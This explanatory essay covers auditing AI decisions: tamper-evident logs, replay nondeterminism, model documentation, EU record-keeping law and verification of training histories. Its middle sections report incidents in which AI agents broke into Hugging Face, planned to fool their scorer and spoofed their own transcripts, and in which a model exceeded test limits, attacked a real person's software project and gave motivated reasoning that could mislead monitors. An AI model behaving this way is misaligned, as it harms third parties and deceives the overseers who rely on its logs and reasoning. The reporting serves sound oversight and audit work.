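Small programs attached to the lender's existing tools would add an entry whenever someone registers a dataset, starts a training run or releases a new version. People would use a short form to record their own decisions, such as approving a change, waiving a standard rule for a limited time or purpose, or attesting that the lender has the right to use certain data. Each of these entries would list the person responsible, the reasons, the conditions and the supporting documents. An auditor could then pull up every entry about the loan model from March to June, and find the approval of the 10 percent cut-off followed by the change itself.

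Software can only add to this file, and a hash chain makes later alterations detectable. Each entry e_t gets a hash h_t, which a function H calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

h_t = H(e_t, h_{t−1})

In a toy version, the entries are three applicants' default probabilities, 13, 6 and 9 percent. H multiplies the entry by 7, adds 3 times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the hashes are 91, 15 and 08. If someone later changes the 13 to a 9, an auditor who recalculates the first hash will get 63 and see that the file still has 91. With such a simple function, a forger could easily find another entry with the same hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

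The chain is weaker against someone who controls the whole file. That person can change the 13 to a 9 and recalculate the hashes as 63, 31 and 56, and the file will pass every check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two remain a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but the auditor also needs some evidence from outside the file. If the lender had sent the latest hash, 08, to a regulator that evening, comparing it with the file would reveal both changes. The proposal allows for digital signatures and outside timestamping services, which a lender should probably treat as essential.

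A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as an engineer changing the cut-off directly on the server or a manager approving the change by phone. Requiring a logged approval before every release can expose some of these gaps, because a release without one stands out. If the log is missing both the release and its approval, nothing looks wrong. The chain also preserves whatever was first written to the file, including false entries.

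To protect privacy, the software that Ojewale and colleagues built can log a hash of each request and answer instead of the text. If the applicant kept an exact copy of her conversation, the lender can hash it and confirm that it is genuine. If she didn't, the lender can't recover the conversation from the hash. Short inputs are an exception, because they can be guessed. Anyone could hash every balance from $0 to $10,000 and see which one matches, so a plain hash of a balance gives her little privacy.

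Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If refusals rose a week after the cut-off changed, the new cut-off may be responsible, or an advertising campaign may have brought in riskier applicants. In their mortgage example, the bank no longer has to reconstruct versions and approvals from memory, but it still has to analyze its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. Their software shows that common training tools can produce such a trail with little extra code. They leave it to future field studies to test whether investigators reach better answers with one.

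### When a replay gives a different answer

The lender can rerun the May regression and get 13.6 percent every time. A large network on a busy server may produce different outputs even with the same parameters, prompt and seed. Servers group requests that arrive together into a batch to use the graphics processors more efficiently. The shape of the batch affects the order in which a processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and that word may change everything the model writes afterwards.

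*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six text-to-image models. It compared images that a model generated alone with images the model generated from the same prompt and seed in a batch. Repeating a run exactly, with the same batch on the same kind of machine, always produced identical images, so the differences came from how the machine ran the model and not from chance.

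Emu3.5 is the closest of these models to a chatbot, because it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. It always picked the most likely next piece, yet none of the 100 images it generated in batches was identical to the version it generated alone. Their average similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. Batching did not affect HiDream-O1 in two of the three number formats tested. Switching to another type of graphics processor could have as large an effect as batching. Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, though some that contained digits were visibly worse.

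For the image model SDXL, batch size seems to have mattered more than the batch's contents. In batches of eight, the same prompt gave the same image in about 98 percent of comparisons, even though the other prompts varied. If this held for the lender's chatbot, a log of batch sizes would help considerably, and the lender would not need to keep other customers' requests to replay hers. Conde and colleagues cite several studies showing that language models have the same basic problem, even with randomness switched off.

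As in training, engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch. Two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, include this option. The LLM-42 system generates the answer the fast way, checks it against the reproducible result and returns to an earlier point if the two differ. These methods are somewhat slower, because the software either gives up the fastest order for each batch or does part of the work twice. Running every request alone would be the most wasteful option. If a processor can handle eight requests together in about the time that one takes, the lender would need up to eight times as many processors.

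A cheaper solution is to store the chatbot's answer, which shows what the applicant read without a replay. The lender can then use replays to check whether the answer was typical. If 97 out of 100 replays produce the claim that balances don't matter, the chatbot has a general fault that has probably misled other customers. If only 2 do, the applicant was unlucky, but the lender still gave her bad advice.

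### What METR learned from transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated using the agents' transcripts, which contain the commands each agent ran, the results, and the reasoning it wrote down. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. Three people worked on it at OpenAI for a total of six days.

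These records were good evidence of what the agents did. METR could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The agents' written reasoning also gave evidence of their motives. Many had written that their tasks were impossible and that they wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and METR concluded that this was apparently the main motive. From the commands alone, a reader might have thought the agents broke into the platform to find test answers, since it held test materials.

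To test how complete the records were, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI supplied.

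The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. In one, the command shown should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though a more skillful forgery might have escaped notice. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when they were recorded. The lender's chatbot may never try anything like this, but the lender should still keep the log where the chatbot cannot reach it.

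Finding the relevant transcripts was difficult too. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger set, every transcript that matched a search for the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. Anthropic's first search for separate incidents involving its Claude models covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to contain a fourth incident, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further cases as serious.

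Nobody can read that much text, so METR also relied on AI agents for most of its analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it, because they ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

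The transcripts could not show why training had produced this behavior. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board. But training was outside the scope of the investigation. The Decoder reports that METR treats such root causes as a separate area of inquiry, which would have to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behavior. METR also could not test its account of the agents' motives by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

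### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was able to do this after a separate incident in the same month. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project.

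In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described this person as part of the simulation. If it attacked because it believed this, better information should have stopped it. The transcripts alone could not show whether that was the reason, and in August AISI described its analysis of what the agent believed as "a mixed picture".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore went back to the moment before the attack and changed what the model had been told. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of an agent's record with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers added facts to this summary, for example that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated realistic responses to the model's commands,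 so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the target.

The added evidence that the victim was real changed the model's stated judgment of the attack but had no detectable effect on whether it attacked. After about four edits, its output more often than not described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about its target.

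Anthropic instead varied the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The attack was therefore repeatable, and the situation alone was not enough to produce it.

Replays have weaknesses that transcripts of real events do not. A model may notice that the responses are artificial and behave differently, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment. The replays covered only cybersecurity tests, and they started from a rewritten summary, so they show what Mythos 5 does in situations very close to the original one rather than in the original itself. The researchers suspect that training had favored finishing tasks over respecting limits, but they lacked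 the information about training needed to confirm it.

The lender could use the same method on a much smaller scale. If it still has the May chatbot and the full conversation, it can replay the conversation 100 times unchanged and 100 times with only the applicant's age changed. If the chatbot discourages her in 60 replays of the original and 20 of the altered version, her age affected the advice. Even with a carefully kept log, the lender could not establish this by reading her single conversation.

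### Written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain what they do. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Auditors can test for it by changing something in the prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed.

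The AISI experiments suggest that the problem persists. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the model's full reasoning in runs where it carried out the attack, looking for any mention of harm to real people or systems. They found such a mention in 11 to 57 percent of these runs, depending on the model. Yet six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. An investigator who found no mention of harm in a transcript could easily conclude that the model did not know it was causing harm.

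A second experiment by the same group used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test. The model may have inferred this earlier without writing it down, or only when asked. An answer given afterwards is a new output, not a record of what happened before, so the lender would learn little by asking its chatbot in November why it gave certain advice in May.

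Written reasoning can also be wrong in a consistent direction. When the researchers asked models whether the target was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI was running the project, though a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model compared, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead a monitor that relies on the model's own account. In an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because its reasoning made its actions look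 acceptable.

The agents in METR's investigation were surprisingly open by comparison. They wrote at length about faking their transcripts, apparently assuming that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. If a company rewarded models for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning might become less candid and so less useful as evidence.

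Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood their incident without the written reasoning, although they had no clear way to verify it. Such reasoning is probably most useful as a source of explanations to test. It suggested that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was a simulation, but the replays then cast doubt on that explanation.

### What to keep and what to delete

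Storage is rarely the obstacle to logging simple decisions, since a million loan applications at 2 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes. Agents produce far longer logs, and many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. Even so, reading them costs more than storing them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days.

Privacy is a harder limit, because a complete log of the lender's chatbot would contain customers' debts, divorces and illnesses. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about an exchange rather than its text, removing personal details, and recording who consults the log. These precautions can remove information that an investigator later needs. If the lender deletes ages from its conversations, it can no longer tell whether age affected the advice.

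Deletion also conflicts with keeping a file that nobody may alter. If the applicant's conversation is part of an entry in the hash chain, erasing it breaks the chain from that point on. The lender can avoid this by keeping the conversation in a separate store and putting only its hash and location in the chain. It should add a long random number to the text before hashing, so that nobody can guess short inputs, and delete this number along with the text. The lender can then still prove that a conversation took place in May, but can no longer replay it or read what the chatbot told her.

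A lender that erases conversations after five months will have no record of a conversation from May when the customer complains in November. If it can't keep every conversation in full, it could keep the short entries for all customers, and the full text for those who have complained and a random sample of the rest, since complaints alone would not be representative.

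## What documentation of data and models preserves

The lender's logs begin when it starts using a model. For anything earlier, an investigator depends on what the model's builders kept, and outsiders usually see only the documents they wrote for others to read. Several standard formats exist for such documents, and they differ in what they describe and when they are written.

### Datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and bills of materials

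Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed describing each dataset in a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Their template has questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses and maintainers. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group during the stage it concerns.

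Datasheets mainly help with the origin question. Their questions include how the creators chose a sample, if the data come from a larger set, and whether and why any information is missing from individual rows. The reporters in Rotterdam could have learned from honest answers how the city had picked the people in its training data. Another question is whether the creators saved the raw data, which matters to anyone who wants to recheck the labels. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. They also don't want software to fill in the datasheets, because they want the creators to think about their choices.

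A model card accompanies a finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes a format that includes the developer, date, version, intended uses, performance measures and decision thresholds, so the lender's card could contain the 10 percent cut-off. The version and cut-off help with a replay, but the parameters are still needed. Error rates for different groups partly answer the function question. They might show that the model wrongly refuses 9 percent of younger applicants and 5 percent of older ones, but not how it would treat a particular person. Developers who can't describe the training data in detail can give minimal information instead, such as how certain characteristics are distributed in it.

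*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for a whole AI service. The supplier completes a FactSheet for its customers, covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. It is similar to the declaration of conformity that suppliers in many industries use to describe a product's history and the tests it has passed. For the lender's chatbot, a FactSheet could cover the software that retrieves policy pages as well as the language model.

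An AI bill of materials extends the parts lists that software companies already use to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. It adds models and datasets, with their versions and licenses, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, support it. Engineers can generate the list automatically each time they build a release, so it is easier to keep current than a document written by hand. If a credit bureau admits that one of its files was faulty, a lender can search its lists for every model trained on that file, but the lists won't show how the file affected those models.

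Model cards and datasheets do little to show who authorized a change. A model card names the developer and a datasheet names the dataset's creators, but finding out who lowered the cut-off in April, and why, requires an audit trail.

### What a summary at release leaves out

A document written at release describes the model the developers chose but usually not the ones they rejected, even though developers reject a lot of work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that it spent $2 million on the final pretraining run of its Granite 3 8B model and another $2 million searching for good training settings.

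The rejected runs affect how far a reader can trust the published score. Suppose an engineer trains 20 networks that differ only in their seeds and releases the best. Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer networks averaged 90.0 percent accuracy. If the engineer's networks had the same average and spread, the best of the 20 would typically score about 90.5 percent through luck alone. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 can't correct for this.

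Rejected labels matter even more. A model card for the hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have recorded that the model predicted total cost, but probably not whether anyone had considered predicting illness instead.

Documents also go out of date. If the lender wrote its card in January, the card gives a cut-off of 15 percent, which was wrong by the time the lender refused the applicant in May. Gebru and colleagues want creators to update the datasheet whenever they update the dataset. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six don't disclose how they number and retire versions.

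People leave some reasons out of the documentation because they seem obvious at the time. An engineer might drop all loans from 2020 because pandemic payment holidays made the records hard to interpret, and not write down why. Five years later, an auditor would find an unexplained gap. In other cases nobody can document the reason because nobody knows it, as when OpenAI unknowingly rewarded talk of goblins.

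### How much developers write down

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43 percent of them (32,111) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, compared with 17 percent for limitations and 15 percent for evaluation. Only 33 percent of the training sections discussed the training data, which works out to about 24 percent of all cards. The researchers used software to detect sections and themes, so they may have missed some descriptions.

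In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and ran to roughly 600 words. Downloads rose moderately, so documentation seems to have some commercial value. However, someone who spends 40 minutes on a model can only summarize what is already available, so a long, tidy card is weak evidence that the developers kept good records.

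More recent checks are smaller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards covered evaluation metrics. This may be an improvement on what Liang and colleagues found, but the sample and criteria differ. For datasets, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that creators describe suitable uses most fully and collection and processing least, although investigators need those last two parts to find out where the data came from.

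The largest developers disclose little about their data. Wan and colleagues scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Five of the indicators cover the properties of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether the description is detailed enough to replicate it. The companies met 15 percent of these on average, with IBM meeting all five and eight companies meeting none. They averaged 31 percent on the indicators for how they acquired their data.

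The overall average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The fall is hard to interpret, because they replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and scored a different set of companies. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

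The index measures what companies publish, not whether the published statements are true. A company that scores zero on training data may still have excellent internal records. IBM's score suggests that disclosure is possible for a company that wants it.

### Repeating ImageNet from its description

Gebru and colleagues hope that a good datasheet will let researchers reconstruct a dataset they can't get. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, is a test of this idea. Its creators gathered candidate photographs from the web, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select the ones that matched each label, and documented the process with unusual care.

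In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed that documentation to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took candidates from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, and from a similar period to the original photographs. They showed workers the candidates in grids of 48, as ImageNet's creators had done, with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The researchers mixed in some original ImageNet photographs, measured how often workers selected them, and picked new photographs with similar selection frequencies.

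Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The best one fell from 83 to 72 percent. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed, so years of tuning models to the old test set probably did not cause it.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers made their final selection, a step that a datasheet might cover in one sentence. They built three test sets from the same candidates and removed wrong labels from each. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they chose the photographs that workers had selected most often. It was 3.2 points lower when they accepted any photograph that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's selection frequencies.

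Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a flaw in the matching and used coins to explain it in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and discards any that land tails. The remaining coins in both piles have identical records, but the fair ones will still land tails about half the time in later flips. Similarly, a Flickr photograph that seven out of ten workers selected may be a difficult one that fewer workers would usually select. This is less likely for an ImageNet photograph with the same count, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the difficult ones.

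Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers, who selected the original ones 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent, so the new set was harder. After the researchers corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

Most of the drop therefore came from a subtle error in the replication, not from a gap in ImageNet's documentation. But Recht and colleagues were careful experts, and it took another study to find the error. Both studies needed the original photographs for comparison. A lender with only a datasheet can't repeat the loans it made ten years ago, and it can't measure how far a re-collected file differs from the old one.

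### Publishing the whole record

Some projects avoid the problem by publishing their data. Ai2 releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models, which made Goodfire's experiments possible. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, also publishes its experiments as they happen. Its researchers describe each experiment in a public GitHub issue before running it, so the public record includes unsuccessful attempts and much else that a model card leaves out.

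Such projects are rare. Many companies call a model open when they have released only its parameters, which help answer the function question but do little to answer the origin question. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

The lender could not publish its borrowers' files without violating their privacy, but it could keep them internally and give an auditor access. Even with access, the auditor may find it too expensive to repeat a large training run.

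### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and a deployer uses it, so a lender that uses a model it built is both.

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date |
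| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the documentation available to authorities for 10 years |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |
| Article 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a harmful decision and the decision's main elements |

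Annex IV is more demanding than a typical model card. It requires providers to document what the system optimizes, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from, how the data were selected, labeled and cleaned, and what changed over the system's life. The responsible people must also date and sign the test reports. A regulator could learn a good deal about origin and something about authorization from such a file, though providers don't have to describe every alternative they tried.

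The logging rules are looser. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a copy of the legal text, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It doesn't list the inputs, parameters and cut-off needed to replay a credit model's decision. The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, and financial institutions keep theirs under the rules for financial records. Springlex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) requires documentation to be kept for ten years from the system's release, so the duty to keep it could end while the system is still in use.

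The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the lender's chatbot, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Four of the five summaries it assessed from other projects met the required standard.

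People can already demand explanations of automated decisions under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

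For the lender, this might mean telling the applicant that it would have accepted her with a balance below about $1,537. It needs the May parameters and cut-off to calculate that figure. It would not have to tell her which past borrowers made the balance count against her.

### When someone else holds the records

The Austrian case also shows that the organization making a decision may not have the information needed to explain it. The phone company refused the customer, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how the assessment worked. The AI Act has a similar gap. Under Article 86, a lender that buys its credit model must explain the model's role to the applicant, but the supplier keeps the technical documentation. Article 18 requires the supplier to make it available to national authorities but gives the lender no right to see it.

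A delayed complaint can make this worse. If the lender refused the applicant on May 4 and she complains on November 20, a supplier that keeps its logs for only the minimum six months may already have deleted them.

A supplier may hold the missing records. Wan and colleagues found that developers who train on rented computers can depend on the cloud company for figures such as energy use. The index therefore gives credit to developers that admit they lack a figure and name the company that has it. The lender could similarly list which supplier holds which records, and for how long. Better still, the contract could require the supplier to keep each version and its logs for as long as an applicant can complain, though a small lender may not have the bargaining power to get this from a large AI company.

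### Whether people are any easier to examine

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that the right rules would make discrimination easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when a person decides alone. A loan officer who refuses a woman has no technical documentation to examine, and may lie about the reason or not know it. Researchers can detect bias across many human decisions, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did by sending employers made-up résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. But such statistics can't establish why one employer rejected one person, and nobody can rerun that employer's decision with only the name changed.

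Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that produced the screener. If the company has stored the screener, an examiner can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. The trainer's materials show which outcome the company chose to predict, which inputs it used and whose records it trained on. The examiner can then try predicting other outcomes, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital data. The company's other files may also contradict its explanation. For example, a firm may say it predicts attendance because that is what it values most, while years of its performance reviews never mention attendance.

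The argument depends on the company storing the data, trainer and screener and letting others examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Rotterdam's reporters, who never got the labels, could carry out only part of such an examination. The framework also leaves out systems that retrain constantly, such as online advertising, where there may be no stored snapshot to examine. It would cover the lender's quarterly model if the lender kept every version and its data, but not a chatbot that a supplier changes without notice.

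Another part of the argument is less convincing for neural networks. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the screener as the mechanical result of the outcome, inputs, data and training procedure. To detect tampering by a company, they suggest that an outsider train a model from the same materials and check whether it is significantly more accurate than the company's. This works well for the one-input regression. But a lender could train 100 equally accurate networks with different seeds and deploy the one that refuses the most women. The outsider's model would be no more accurate, so the test would not detect the lender's choice. The training procedure is one of the human choices they want to regulate, so their approach could cover this trick, but only if lenders also had to keep a record of the 99 networks they rejected.

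Many decisions involve both a model and a person. If a loan officer can override the model's score, good records will show every case in which she did, but her reasons will be as hard to verify as they were before the lender had a model.

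## Checking a claimed training history against the model

A datasheet or training log can be false from the start. Suppose the lender tells a regulator that it trained its May network only on its own borrowers, but a former employee says it also used a data broker's file that it had no right to use. The regulator has the finished network and the lender's account of its training. With the one-input regression, she could refit the model to the lender's file and check whether she got the same two numbers. Retraining a network takes as much computation as the original run, and rounding differences can lead to different parameters even in a rerun that follows the original procedure.

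### Recomputing selected steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a run in short pieces. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and logs the settings, the examples used in each step and a hash of those examples. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares her parameters W′ with the next checkpoint in the log, W. She accepts the piece if the distance between them is within a tolerance δ:

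d(W′, W) ≤ δ

To save work, she checks only the pieces with the largest parameter changes in each pass through the data, because real training steps tend to be small and a faked history is likely to contain a jump. She also tests whether the starting parameters look random. In one small image network, the parameters stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps, so a developer can't easily pass off a partly trained network as a new one. If the lender started from a supplier's network, it needs a similar log from the supplier.

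The tolerance is necessary because the verifier's hardware rounds differently. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a 20-layer network trained for 78,000 steps, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave about 0.96, nearly the distance to an unrelated network, and deterministic settings reduced this only to 0.57. Saving checkpoints about once per pass through the training data, as many engineers already do, kept the error well below 1.

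A check that tolerates rounding error also accepts slightly different training data. For example, the one-parameter model that moves halfway to its target goes from 0 to 2 when the target is 4. A target of 4.001 would move it to 2.0005, which also passes if δ is 0.001.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to catch a thief who has only the finished model and claims to have trained it. The lender has the real log as well, and could alter it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed checks for a developer who lies about its data. One uses the fact that a network fits an example best just after training on it. For an example d and parameters W, they define memorization as:

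M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

To hide the broker's file, the lender would have to list other borrowers in its place, and M should then not rise for those borrowers at the next checkpoint. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold at the 10th percentile of the change in M among held-out examples. If 4 percent of the examples that the lender lists for a piece fall below this threshold, the lender skipped at most about 40 percent of them (4/10), because about 10 percent of skipped examples should fall below it, as held-out examples do.

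These checks can require as little as 1.3 percent of the computing used for training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. The verifier also has to see the training data and parameters, and the lender has to trust her to keep them secret.

### Matching a run on different hardware

The verifier would need no tolerance if her parameters matched the lender's exactly. OPEN-1B's special arithmetic routines make an exact match possible, but they are slow. Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get an exact match across different types of ordinary graphics processors.

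In their method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the network. This removes most differences between their machines, but sometimes two nearly equal results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's machine gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. For values already very close to a rounded number, the trainer logs that the auditor should round as usual.

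With this log, three types of processor produced identical parameters, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log took up 18 to 96 megabytes per step. At 96 megabytes per step, training the image network for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures would produce a log of about 7.5 terabytes. Saving GPT-2's parameters at every step would take more than 140 times as much space as its log. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting.

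If the auditor's result differs, the two parties compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where the runs first differed. They start at the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range that contains the first difference, so 1,024 checkpoints require about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to recompute only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the next one. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

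The auditor still has to repeat the entire run, and Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work the case where training is spread across many machines. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but they cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters, compared with 6 seconds for a similar step using their own method.

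### Different data, same parameters

An exact match shows that the stated data could have produced the network. Other data might have produced it too, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying cases in which a company says that its model no longer depends on data a person asked it to delete.

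They compare two datasets, D and D′, with the same starting parameters and training procedure. D′ forges D if every log of training on D has a counterpart that passes through the same checkpoints but uses only examples from D′. Each step may be off by at most ε. If w_t is the checkpoint at step t, x′_t the substitute examples and g the training update, the condition is:

d(w_{t+1}, g(w_t, x′_t)) ≤ ε

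Two datasets are forgeable if training on either one can produce the same model updates as training on the other. The simplest case is two borrowers with identical records, because the update is the same whichever borrower's record the lender uses.

Thudi and colleagues prove that when ε is zero, two datasets are forgeable exactly when they can produce the same set of models. If one of two forgeable datasets includes a certain borrower and the other doesn't, the lender could have reached any of these models with or without his data. Nobody can prove which it did from the parameters or the checkpoints, since both histories share them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can give auditable evidence only about the procedure it ran.

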